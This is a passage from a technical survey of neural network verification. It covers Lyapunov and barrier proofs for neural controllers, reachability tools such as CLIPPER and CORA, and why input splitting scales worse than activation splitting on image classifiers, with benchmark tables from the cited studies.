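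The condition can't hold everywhere, because most systems have states from which no controller can recover. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the equilibrium and a limit ρ, and prove stability for the states in B where V is below ρ. Every state x in B must satisfy

(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

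A state that meets the first alternative moves to another state in B with a lower V, so the argument applies again at the next step. The second alternative excuses states outside the region. To write this as a single margin, let D(x) = (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)), and let e(x) be the distance from g(x) to the nearest face of B, counted as negative if g(x) is outside. The condition holds at x when

max( min(D(x), e(x)), V(x) − ρ ) ≥ 0.

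Yang and colleagues build positivity into the formula for V, so the verifier doesn't have to check it. One of their two designs is a quadratic function whose matrix is always positive definite. The other takes the absolute difference between a network's output at a given state and its output at the equilibrium, then adds a term that grows with distance from the equilibrium.

Earlier methods required the decrease condition on the whole of B and then took the largest set of the form V(x) < c that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues show how much of the safe region this can miss. In their example, the system has two state variables and its next state is 0.9x, V = x₁² + x₂², and B is the square where both variables run from −1 to 1. The older approach certifies the circle of radius 1, but every state in the square is safe, and the square has 27% more area. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that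 moves only in a vertical plane, the older condition failed completely, and gradient-based searches kept finding violations during training.

To find the largest valid ρ, the verifier tries a value, raises it if the proof succeeds and lowers it if the proof fails. Each trial is a complete verification problem.

### The vanishing margin

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both zero, so D is zero however good the controller is. Bisection is not guaranteed to finish in that case.

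Suppose a system has one state, running from −1 to 1, and its next state is x + 0.5u. The controller is u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, so the next state is 0.5x. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the decrease margin is

D(x) = 0.9x² − 0.25x² = 0.65x².

A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets 0.9a² − 0.25b² as its lower bound on a box [a, b] with a ≥ 0. On [0, 1] this is −0.25. The upper half, [0.5, 1], just fails with −0.025, and its two halves both pass. The lower half fails with −0.0625, and so does every later box that touches zero. The bound there gets four times closer to zero with each halving but never reaches it. (Here the verifier could combine the two terms algebraically, but it usually can't when V and the physics are complicated.)

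One remedy is to accept a slightly negative margin. In a code example by Li and colleagues, the verifier accepts violations of up to 0.000001. With that tolerance, the box touching zero passes after nine halvings on each side, and the whole proof takes 71 bound computations. Making the tolerance four times smaller adds only eight bound computations.

The computation grows so slowly because the problem looks the same at every scale near the equilibrium. Each further halving adds a ring with about as many boxes as the previous one. The number of boxes per ring still grows exponentially with the number of states.

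A tolerance also weakens the conclusion. If each step guarantees only that V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9·V(x) + ε, then V is guaranteed to fall only to about 10ε. For ε = 0.000001, this proves that the example's state ends within about 0.003 of zero, but not that it converges to zero.

The other remedy is to skip a small region around the equilibrium. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues require the decrease only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. They also require that the state never crosses the faces of B outward while V is at most c₂. These conditions prove that every trajectory starting inside B with V at most c₂ reaches the region where V is at most c₁ in finite time and stays there. In discrete time, a state inside the skipped region could jump out of it in one step, so the verifier would have to rule that out separately.

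A mistake in the skipped region can invalidate a proof. Yang and colleagues found one in the code for an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming. For an aircraft model with six state variables, the method was supposed to skip a state only if every variable was within 0.1 of zero, in a box that ran from −1 to 1 in each variable. The code skipped a state if any variable was that close, so it excluded about 47% of the box instead of a millionth. After the original developers corrected the error, their program could no longer successfully train a controller for that aircraft.

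Yang and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing cuts to favor those at the equilibrium. In the one-state example, a cut at zero makes both neurons stable on each side.

### Processing boxes in batches

The verifier in these studies, alpha-beta-CROWN, treats the controller, the physics and V as one function, represented as a graph of simple operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. Li and colleagues describe a proof attempt as having three stages.

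The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following the margin's gradient downhill from many starting states at once. If that finds nothing, it computes one bound on the margin over the whole box. It works backward from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with a linear lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of the operation's coefficient. The result is a linear lower bound in the state variables alone, whose minimum over the box is easy to compute. The backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, but bounding each nonlinear operation also requires bounds on its inputs. Running the same procedure on earlier parts of the graph gives the tightest input bounds.

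If the bound isn't positive, the verifier runs the usual branch-and-bound loop on the state, but takes boxes off the list in batches and bounds each batch in parallel on the graphics processor. If a box fails, the verifier halves it along its longest edge or along the dimension with the largest coefficient-times-width score.

Conditions joined by "or" need no extra splitting. The verifier bounds each alternative separately and discards the box if any bound is positive. For the stability condition, this quickly removes boxes where V is above ρ throughout. Each requirement joined by "and" becomes a separate problem on the list.

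Verifying a continuous-time system also requires the slope of V, because V changes at a rate equal to its slope times the rate of change of the state. Li and colleagues add the slope calculation to the graph, so the verifier can bound it like any other operation.

### Stability proofs and their cost

Yang and colleagues report these verification times for controllers they trained themselves:

| System | Dimensions of the box | Time |
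|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with a lidar sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller can't measure the full state, a second network estimates it. The box then has to cover the estimate as well as the true state, which doubles the number of dimensions.

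Network size does not explain the long times. In the eight-dimensional case, the controller and the estimator each have two layers of 8 neurons, and V is quadratic. The pendulum whose full state is measured has larger networks but takes half a minute.

Yang and colleagues also ran their verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, on models trained with the earlier mixed-integer method, whose solver branches on activations. On the two-state pendulum, alpha-beta-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, most of it start-up time, and the solver took 7.8. On a four-state cart balancing a pole, alpha-beta-CROWN took 129 seconds and the solver 448. On the six-state aircraft, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds respectively, both using the faulty region. The methods also differ in how they compute bounds and in the condition they check, so the type of split may account for only part of the difference.

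*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports box counts. On 40 instances of a Lyapunov benchmark from the annual competition, alpha-beta-CROWN examined 142 million boxes in under two minutes, or more than a million per second. On a planar quadrotor, the verifier had not finished after three days, but when it also trimmed each box with linear constraints, it completed the proof in about 22 hours, after examining 1.1 billion boxes. A version of the problem with a larger stable region took 29 hours with the same trimming.

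A controller can also be trained to be easier to verify. Li and colleagues describe a training method that divides the state space into boxes and adjusts the network to raise the verifier's lower bound on each box. If training can't make the bound positive on some box, the method splits that box and continues. On a planar quadrotor, the resulting controller took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

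Safety proofs often use a barrier function h instead, which is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. In continuous time, a sufficient condition is that, wherever h ≥ 0,

(rate of change of h) + α·h ≥ 0

for some α > 0. This allows h to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so the state never leaves the safe region. The verifier checks that every state in a surrounding box either satisfies this inequality or has h < 0.

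Barrier conditions avoid the vanishing margin. At an equilibrium inside the safe region, h isn't changing, so the margin is α·h, which is positive. For example, if x changes at the rate −x, h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the margin is 1 + x², which is at least 1. A barrier proof may therefore need fewer boxes than a stability proof for the same system, but Li and colleagues give no run times or box counts to test this.

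Some control properties add input dimensions. If an unknown disturbance such as wind affects the system, the input box must also include the disturbance's possible values. Proving contraction, which means that nearby trajectories always move closer together, doubles the number of dimensions because the verifier must cover both a state and a small displacement from it.

### How looseness builds up over time

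A Lyapunov or barrier proof uses a condition on one step or instant to establish a property for all future time. Reachability analysis instead follows a set of starting states for a fixed number of steps and checks that they reach a goal or avoid unsafe states. The ACAS Xu properties in earlier sections each concern only a single advisory, so proving them doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart.

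If the verifier encloses the possible states in an upright box after each step and starts the next step from that box, the errors compound, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose each step rotates a two-state system by 0.1 radians about the origin. A square of starting states keeps its size and shape, but the upright box around it after one step is cos 0.1 + sin 0.1, or about 1.095, times as wide. After 50 steps, the computed box is about 93 times as wide as the original square.

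Cutting the initial set into smaller boxes reduces the error in proportion to their width. With 100 parts per side, or 10,000 boxes, each final box is about 0.93 times as wide as the original square. But the error still grows at the same rate, so keeping it at that level requires doubling the number of parts per side roughly every eight further steps. Each doubling multiplies the number of boxes by four in a system with two states and by 64 in a system with six.

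A better method for this example writes each later state as a linear expression in the starting state, much as ReluVal carries expressions from layer to layer. For a pure rotation, the expressions stay exact for any number of steps. Nonlinear physics and unstable neurons add error at every step, so long trajectories may also need cuts. Some methods instead bound the whole trajectory with a Lipschitz constant.

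### Closing the Loop

*Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, combines linear expressions over many steps with branch and bound. Its verifier, CLIPPER, links a copy of the controller and the physics for each time step into a single graph. Akinwande and colleagues wanted to keep the precision of mixed-integer methods, which treat the physics and the network together but are too slow for large networks.

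CLIPPER bounds a nonlinear term in the physics using guaranteed lower and upper values at the points of a grid. It chooses a slope for a plane and raises the plane as far as possible without crossing above any of the lower values. This gives a valid lower bound over the whole box, and the upper bound works the same way. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can improve the slopes by gradient descent. On a model of a car, CLIPPER took 12 seconds to compute these bounds for the first 15 steps. An alternative that relaxed each sine and product separately took 88 seconds, but it enclosed the states in about a third of the volume that CLIPPER needed.

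CLIPPER can make three kinds of cut:

- It can cut the initial set, which is ordinary input splitting.
- It can cut the range of a state variable at a later step.
- It can split on a neuron in any copy of the controller.

A cut at a later step resembles an activation cut, because both set a condition on a quantity computed partway through. The corresponding boundary in the initial set may be slanted or curved. For each piece, CLIPPER recomputes the boxes for all later steps and then tightens the bounds with linear expressions.

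Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from ARCH-COMP 2025, a verification competition for control systems, after converting the physics to discrete time steps. Four of the specifications are false. On the other eight, the times to a proof in seconds were:

| Problem | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | failed | 12.0 |
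| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | failed | 562 |
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | failed | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
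| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |

CLIPPER found proofs for six of the eight problems and CORA for five. CORA encloses states in more flexible shapes than boxes and can also split the initial set. CORA was faster on the car and both navigation problems, probably because those systems rotate the set of states and CLIPPER reports its results as axis-aligned boxes. CLIPPER compensated with more splits, which took time.

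Partitioning the initial set was not enough for immrax, which bounds each step with intervals. It failed on both navigation problems with the starting positions split into a 15 × 15 grid, and on the car problem with the starting headings split into two ranges. OvertPoly, a mixed-integer method that bounds the physics on the same kind of grid as CLIPPER, was 24 to 800 times slower than CLIPPER on the three problems it could handle.

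CLIPPER never selected a neuron split in any of the 12 problems. The car's controller has 500 neurons, but only 7 were unstable in the first pass, so most of the looseness came from the physics. This is only indirect evidence for splitting the state on such systems, because CLIPPER ranks splits by a rough gradient score and Akinwande and colleagues did not force it to split on neurons for comparison.

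One experiment compared input cuts alone with a combination of input cuts and cuts at later steps, allowing 96 pieces in each case. The combination gave a final set with 1.4 times less volume for the car and 1.7 times less for attitude control, but took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Volume exaggerates the improvement when there are several dimensions. Averaged over the dimensions, the sets from input cuts alone were only 8% to 9% wider. Input splitting alone therefore gets most of the benefit on these two systems.

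### Avoiding a collision from camera images

In the adaptive cruise control problem, a car follows another that brakes suddenly. The following car must keep a gap of 10 meters plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. CLIPPER proved in half a second that the car keeps this gap for five seconds.

Emergency braking from camera images is much harder. In a study by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), which Akinwande and colleagues build on, a car must stop before it hits an obstacle. The state is only the distance and the speed, but the controller takes an image as input. An image-generating network replaces the camera. It has four extra inputs that vary the image and can change at every step. Following the system for three steps therefore involves 14 input dimensions, two for the starting state and four for each image.

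Cai, Fan and Bak divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They used simulation to find unsafe cells and alpha-beta-CROWN to prove others safe, over at most three control steps at a time. This left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of them, leaving 2,752. One of their three methods settled some of these cells without bounding the network, using only the speed the car is certain to lose to drag.

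They split the initial and later states but not the neurons, and expect the remaining cells to need activation splits too. This is plausible because the physics is linear and the image networks are large, so most of the looseness must come from the networks.

### How many state variables are feasible

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier methods for neural Lyapunov functions that relied on complete solvers handled at most four state variables. Their largest proof covers eight dimensions, and they call dimension the main remaining obstacle. In Akinwande and colleagues' reachability tests, the largest systems with a completed proof have six state variables. CLIPPER computed the reachable states of a 12-state airplane in 14.6 seconds, but the airplane's specification is false, so no proof was possible. No tool solved the 12-state quadrotor.

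The number of boxes explains much of this limit. Halving every state range three times produces about 262,000 boxes with six states, 17 million with eight and 69 billion with twelve. At about 14,000 boxes per second, the rate in Zhou and colleagues' 22-hour quadrotor proof, verifying them would take 19 seconds, 20 minutes and eight weeks, respectively.

A reachability problem can have fewer input dimensions to split than it has states. The quadrotor and airplane problems each have 12 states, but only six vary in the initial set. Every tool failed on spacecraft docking, even though it has only four states and linear dynamics. Its initial set is wide, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106, and its controller has 512 hidden neurons with smooth activations.

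## Why input splitting fails on images

Twelve state variables are already too many for most verifiers that split the state. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a camera image has many thousands. If every pixel can vary independently, input splitting soon needs more boxes than any computer could process.

### Counting the boxes

Suppose the bound on a box of width s is off by at most C·s^p, where p is the convergence order, and the smallest margin over the original box is m. A piece is sure to pass once its looseness is below m, so its width must satisfy

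C·s^p < m, or s < (m/C)^(1/p).

If the original box has sides of width w, each side needs about w(C/m)^(1/p) pieces. A uniform grid combines every piece of one side with every piece of the others, so over d inputs it has about

(w(C/m)^(1/p))^d

boxes. With ten pieces per side, that is 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10^784 for 784 inputs.

A bound of higher order reduces the number of pieces per side but doesn't change the exponent, which is the number of inputs. If w is 1 and C/m is 100, going from order 1 to order 2 cuts the pieces per side from 100 to 10. Five inputs then need 100,000 boxes instead of 10 billion, but 784 inputs still need 10^784, down from 10^1568. The lower limit for methods that use only a Lipschitz constant and the worst case of the cluster problem have the same exponent. C usually also grows with the number of inputs, because each neuron adds up more uncertain quantities.

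If the looseness over the original box is already below m, one box is enough, however many inputs there are. But with 784 inputs, cutting each side of the box in two already makes about 10^236 boxes, too many to check, so there is very little between this easy case and a hopeless one.

### When adaptive cutting helps

A real verifier stops cutting a box as soon as the bound there is positive, so it doesn't use a uniform grid. In the best case, one of the two halves passes after every cut, and halving all 784 ranges takes 784 cuts and only 1,569 bound computations.

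This rarely happens when all the inputs matter about equally. Take the small network that adds 2x and −x, give each input its own copy, and let the margin be

m + (2x₁ − x₁) + … + (2x_d − x_d),

with every input between 0 and 1. The true minimum is m, but plain interval arithmetic lets each bracket fall to −1, so its lower bound is m − d. Cutting an input at 0.5 raises the bound by 1 in the upper half and by 0.5 in the lower half.

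Now let m be 0.9d, so that the bound falls short by 0.1d. With five inputs the shortfall is 0.5, and three boxes are enough for the proof. With 784 inputs it is 78.4, and the branch that always keeps the upper half needs 79 cuts. Every other branch is at least as deep, so the proof needs at least 2^79 boxes, or about 6 × 10^23. Symbolic intervals would prove this property without any cuts, but they have the same problem when unstable neurons spread the looseness evenly over the inputs.

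Adaptive cutting also helps little when a kink runs diagonally through the box. If a neuron sums 784 inputs that each range from −1 to 1, halving every range creates 2^784 pieces, and the neuron remains unstable in all but two of them.

The number of boxes can be far lower if a few inputs cause most of the looseness. Suppose the looseness is proportional to the input widths and totals 1, and the margin is 0.2. If five of the 784 inputs contribute 0.18 each and the other 779 contribute 0.1 together, the verifier only has to split the five. Splitting each into ten pieces reduces the total looseness to 0.19 and produces 100,000 boxes. If all 784 inputs contribute equally, each has to be split into at least five pieces, which produces about 10^548 boxes.

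Lemesle and colleagues note that image inputs are often so interconnected that a verifier has to split several of them to gain precision.

### What one cut achieves

The same problem affects a single input cut. If a first-layer neuron adds up d inputs with equal weights and ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by a fraction of 1/(2d). That is 10% for five inputs, as mentioned earlier, but only 0.064% for 784. An activation cut on the neuron removes all of its looseness in either case.

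An input cut affects every neuron in the layer, so a fair comparison has to add up these small effects. If a neuron's range is centered on zero, halving one of the d inputs shrinks the area of the neuron's relaxation triangle by a fraction 1/d. Over n such neurons, the cut removes as much area as n/d whole triangles, while an activation cut removes one. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer, so an input cut could remove the equivalent of ten triangles. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 512 neurons in its first layer, it could remove the equivalent of 0.65 triangles.

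This is only a rough guide, because it ignores the deeper layers and assumes that every neuron in the first layer is unstable. With fewer unstable neurons, the input cut removes even less.

### ReluVal on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Their network has two hidden layers of 512 neurons and classifies 98.28% of the test images correctly. Each pixel could change independently by up to a fixed radius, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 random images safe at radius 1 and 721 at radius 2. At larger radii, the share proved safe fell quickly toward zero and more runs timed out.

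They also report proofs for 39.4% of 5,000 images overall, for radii up to 5. If the total counts 1,000 images at each of five radii, only about 290 of the proofs were at radii 3, 4 and 5 combined.

A search that had to halve just 50 pixels on every branch would produce 2^50 boxes, about 10^15, so most of the proofs at radius 1 must have needed few splits or none. The high score at that radius therefore doesn't show that bisection works with 784 inputs.

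Many of the images that ReluVal failed to verify at radius 5 were probably safe. Its successor, Neurify, was tested on 100 random images at that radius, on a network with the same layers and almost the same accuracy. It proved 79 of them safe and found counterexamples for 8.

### How Neurify works

The team that built ReluVal also built Neurify. Because bisection works so badly with many inputs, they replaced it in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* with splits on unstable ReLUs, which they call overestimated nodes.

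They also improved the relaxation. Where ReluVal often falls back on constants for an unstable neuron, Neurify keeps a linear expression on both sides. For a neuron with input z between l and u, its output h satisfies

u·z/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top of the usual triangle, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. Both stay within −ul/(u − l) of the ReLU, and the team proved that no other straight line on the same side has a smaller maximum error. If z runs from −1 to 1, that error is 0.5, whereas ReluVal's upper constant can be off by 1. One drawback is that the lower line drops below zero when z is negative, which a ReLU never does.

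On the two-input network with the margin 5 − a − b, the two upper lines add up to exactly 4, so the margin is at least 1. Neurify's relaxation proves this property without splitting the input, while ReluVal has to split it into quarters. In deeper layers, the lower and upper expressions for z usually differ, so Neurify computes separate limits and a separate slope for each. On three networks that classify digits, the relaxation gave output ranges about half as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic.

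If the relaxation isn't enough, Neurify refines it as follows:

1. Rank the unstable neurons by how strongly they can affect the output, using the network's gradient, and pick the top one.
2. Create one case where its input is positive and one where it is zero or negative. The neuron is linear in both.
3. For each case, ask a linear programming solver whether any input in the box meets the neuron's condition and makes the relaxed margin negative.

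If the solver finds no such input, the case is proved. If it finds one, Neurify runs the real network on it to check whether it is a true counterexample. If the input is only a product of the relaxation, Neurify splits another neuron. The solver receives the neuron's condition as a constraint, so Neurify avoids the problem of naive activation cuts that leave the bounds unchanged.

### Neurify on ACAS Xu

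As published, Neurify splits on neurons, though it is often described as an input splitter, perhaps because it grew out of ReluVal. The supplement to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* plots the running times of 37 ACAS Xu proofs against the depth of the search tree for neuron refinement, so Neurify must have split on neurons even there. Bunel and colleagues also classify it as a verifier that splits on ReLUs. The released program may differ from the published method.

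Neurify was on average about 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu. The speedup doesn't show which kind of split is better, because Neurify also changed the relaxation.

### Neurify on larger networks

A better comparison uses three digit classifiers with 48 to 1,024 ReLUs and a limit of ten minutes per image. Adding the new relaxation to ReluVal while keeping bisection settled 15% more cases on average, counting both proofs and counterexamples. With neuron splits instead of bisection, the improvement over ReluVal was up to 65%. But the version with neuron splits also uses a linear programming solver, so part of its gain may come from better bounds.

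The team also measured what neuron splits add to the relaxation on a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. These are the results for 100 images at each radius:

| Radius | Unsettled, relaxation only | Unsettled, with neuron splits | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
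| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The last two columns give the results with neuron splits. At radius 5, the splits settled 46 more images, mostly by proving them safe. From radius 10 upward, they also settled more images, but almost always by finding counterexamples.

Neurify also ran on three malware detectors with 545,334 inputs each and settled 1,262 of 1,500 cases within an hour per case. This is weak evidence that it can complete proofs with so many inputs, because one table in the paper lists most of the settled cases as proofs and another lists them as violations.

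### Input and activation splitting on robust networks

Bunel and colleagues tested splitting on inputs and splitting on activations on two digit classifiers trained to resist small changes to the image. The larger classifier has the same layers as Neurify's convolutional network, and the smaller one has 1,226 ReLUs. The perturbation radii were about 28 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 255, much larger than in the ReluVal tests.

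The first experiment used easy properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, and the other verifiers had the same time limit. BaBSB, which splits on inputs, solved some of them but did much worse than MIPplanet. BaBSR, which splits on neurons, did better than MIPplanet. But splitting on neurons was not enough by itself, since four other verifiers that do so (Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify) solved none of the properties.

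BaBSR did well partly because it can choose a neuron quickly, scoring every neuron in one backward pass through the network. A neuron's score is roughly the height of its relaxation triangle, −ul/(u − l), times the neuron's weight in the bound, with a correction for its bias. BaBSB computes 1,568 trial bounds for each choice, so its poor result reflects how slowly it chooses a split as well as the small effect of each split. reluBaB needs very little computation to choose its neuron, but it recomputes the tightest available bounds after every split, which is too slow on networks of this size.

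Bunel and colleagues give another reason why input splitting fails, which they consider more important than the computation needed to choose a split. In a large network, they argue, input splits are only a small share of the possible splits. This can't be the main explanation, because input splitting works well on ACAS Xu networks, where that share is even smaller. An ACAS Xu network has 60 neurons for each input, while the larger digit classifier has about six.

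Bunel and colleagues ran only BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN (a verifier from ETH Zurich) on the full set of 2,200 properties, with a one-hour limit per property. BaBSR did best overall, but MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest properties of the smaller network. They suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits.

Six of Bunel and colleagues' PCAMNIST networks have the same margin and hidden layers of the same size, but take between 5 and 784 inputs. Each input is a principal component of the digit images, a weighted combination of pixels, and the components are ordered by how much the images vary along them. The networks predict whether the digit is odd or even. Extra inputs slowed almost every method, including those that split on neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that input splitting suffers most. Each network also had to be trained separately, so the weights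 differ. Test accuracy ranged from 87.3% with five inputs to 98.84% with 500.

### Changes with few dimensions

The exponent in the box count doesn't have to be the number of pixels. What matters is the perturbation dimension, the number of independent quantities that the property allows to vary. If an image only becomes brighter or darker, one number t determines every pixel:

pixel i = xᵢ + t.

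A verifier can add a linear layer in front of the network to compute the pixels from t. The combined network has one input, so cutting that input into ten pieces gives ten boxes. Each cut on t halves the range of every first-layer neuron, while a cut on one of 784 independent pixels narrows it by only 0.064%. The ranges also start narrower, because the effects of positive and negative weights partly cancel when all the pixels rise together.

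A contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so it also takes one dimension. Brightness and contrast together take two dimensions, and splitting each into ten pieces gives 100 boxes.

Neurify does use bisection for these properties. It halves every pixel's range at once, which gives one box where every pixel is darker and one where every pixel is brighter. These two boxes are enough because the pixels change together, whereas they would miss almost all combinations if the pixels could vary independently. Because the pixels change together, ReluVal's convergence formula, which covers only the boxes along the diagonal, would also be valid for a brightness change.

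*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports results for DAVE, a network that steers a car from camera images. It has 30,000 inputs and more than 10,000 ReLUs. The property is that the steering angle changes by less than 30 degrees, and Neurify had an hour for each of ten images:

| Change | Size | Safe | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently | up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
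| Each pixel independently | up to 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brightness | up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Contrast | factor down to 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | factor down to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Neurify settled all ten images for brightness changes of up to 10, but only half when each pixel could change by up to 1. This is partly because brightness is a milder test. With changes of up to 10, every image has a counterexample if the pixels vary independently, but none does if they all change together. Even a one-dimensional search can time out, as it did in the unsettled cases with larger brightness changes. Each bound takes longer to compute on a network this large, and some margins may be close to zero.

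Rotation has only one dimension, the angle, but pixel values don't change linearly as the image turns, so the verifier first has to bound each pixel's value over a range of angles. The geometric method described earlier does this with piecewise linear functions. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts makes three dimensions.

An image generator can also reduce the dimension, as in the cGAN benchmark, where the verifier has only five inputs to cut.

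### Activation splitting is exponential too

Worst-case counts don't explain why activation splitting does better than input splitting on images, because activation splitting also has an exponential worst case, with 2^n cases for n unstable neurons. For a network with 4,804 ReLUs, that limit is about 10^1446, far more than the 10^784 boxes in a grid with ten pieces per input dimension.

Activation splitting branches only on unstable neurons, and a small perturbation radius may leave few of them. If 20 neurons are unstable, about a million cases are enough, whether the image has 784 pixels or 30,000. A few well-chosen splits may also remove most of the looseness in the bound. Input splitting can require cuts on dozens of pixels along every branch to improve the bound even modestly.

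This advantage shrinks as the radius grows and more neurons become unstable. On Neurify's convolutional network, the number of proofs fell from 86 at radius 5 to 1 at radius 10. Across 97 proofs on ACAS Xu and digit networks, Neurify's running time grew exponentially with the depth of the search.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues also found, in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), that each split helps less when many neurons are unstable, especially if the bounds are loose. Their verifier, MN-BaB, splits only on neurons and is designed to need fewer splits. It adds constraints that each cover several neurons, which rule out combinations of values that a separate triangle relaxation for each neuron would allow. On difficult networks, this raised the share of images that were both correctly classified and proved safe by as much as 28%.

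Another approach is to start with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, as Zhang, Bandara and colleagues do in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). On 690 image-classification problems, their verifier was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small color photographs. The gains were largest when the property was false, because search order makes little difference to a proof.

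## Methods that combine input and activation splitting

Input splitting and activation splitting have different strengths, so several verifiers use both. The simplest choose one kind of split for each problem. Others split the input along a neuron's activation boundary, shrink the input box with linear constraints, or divide the input region among processors that then split on activations. Many of these methods need fewer subproblems but take longer on each one, so they aren't necessarily faster.

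### Choosing one kind of cut

PyRAT's developers choose its mode for each benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that it splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, using heuristics such as ReCIPH to pick the dimension, and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it uses a GPU. The choice can affect the guarantee as well as the speed, because PyRAT's protection against rounding errors works only on a CPU, according to Lemesle and colleagues.

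alpha-beta-CROWN also supports both cuts. In their tests of it, Zhou and colleagues used input cuts for ACAS Xu, for Lyapunov conditions and for nn4sys, a set of networks used in computer systems. They used activation cuts for image classifiers, including a vision transformer. For the competition benchmarks they kept the settings that alpha-beta-CROWN had used in the competition.

Switching between input and activation splitting adds nothing to the time per subproblem, but the wrong choice can make the search too slow to finish. Network size alone is not a good basis for choosing, since TLL Verify Bench has very large networks with only two inputs. If the right choice is unclear, a verifier could run both searches in parallel, which takes at most about twice the computation of the faster search alone.

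A verifier can also choose between input and activation splits at every step, so one search tree can contain both. CORA uses both together, and CLIPPER ranks them against each other, although it never split on a neuron in its published tests. The two are hard to rank fairly because smear values and neuron scores measure different things. The verifier could instead try both splits and compare the resulting bounds, as BaBSB does with input splits, but each trial takes extra computation.

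### Cutting along a neuron's boundary

A first-layer neuron switches between inactive and active at a flat surface in the input space, such as the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 in the earlier two-input network. Splitting the input space along that surface also splits on that neuron's activation.

In *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020), Anderson, Ma and colleagues found a finite set of such cuts that removes all the error of the standard linear program. For a network with one hidden layer, the set has one cut per neuron, which makes every neuron stable in every piece. With n neurons this can take 2^n linear programs, so they also looked for the best single cut. In a longer version, *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), they proved that finding the cut that leaves the smallest actual error is NP-hard,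 and they minimized a worst-case bound on the error instead.

That limit is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose the neuron's input lies between l and u, and its weight in the quantity to be bounded from above is c. The term is

c·u(m − l)/(u − l) if c is positive, and |c|·m if c is negative.

Here m is an upper bound on how much the neuron's input differs between the points that maximize the relaxed and true problems, and it never exceeds u. If the two points coincide, m is zero, and the term is c times the height of the relaxation triangle for a positive weight and zero for a negative one. If nothing is known about the distance between the points, m equals u and the term is |c|·u for either sign.

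Splitting on a neuron removes its term, so it is natural to split on the neuron with the largest term. But the largest term can be misleading when the value of m is crude. For example, a neuron with l = −0.01 and u = 10 then scores 10|c|, although its triangle relaxation is only about 0.01 high.

DCut, the verifier that Hjort and Rezine built on ReluVal, extends slanted cuts to deeper layers. In those layers a neuron's input is usually not a linear function of the network's inputs, but symbolic bounds enclose it between two linear expressions. DCut works as follows:

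1. Bound the network over the current region and pick an unstable neuron.
2. Form three pieces. In one, the neuron's lower expression is at least zero, so the neuron is active. In another, its upper expression is at most zero, so it is inactive. In the last, zero lies between the two expressions and the neuron's state remains open.
3. Use linear programs to discard any piece that contains no inputs.
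4. For each remaining piece, change the axes so that one of them is perpendicular to the cut, and find the piece's limits along every new axis with linear programs.
5. Bound the network on the new box, then once more in the original coordinates, and keep the tightest limits found for each neuron.

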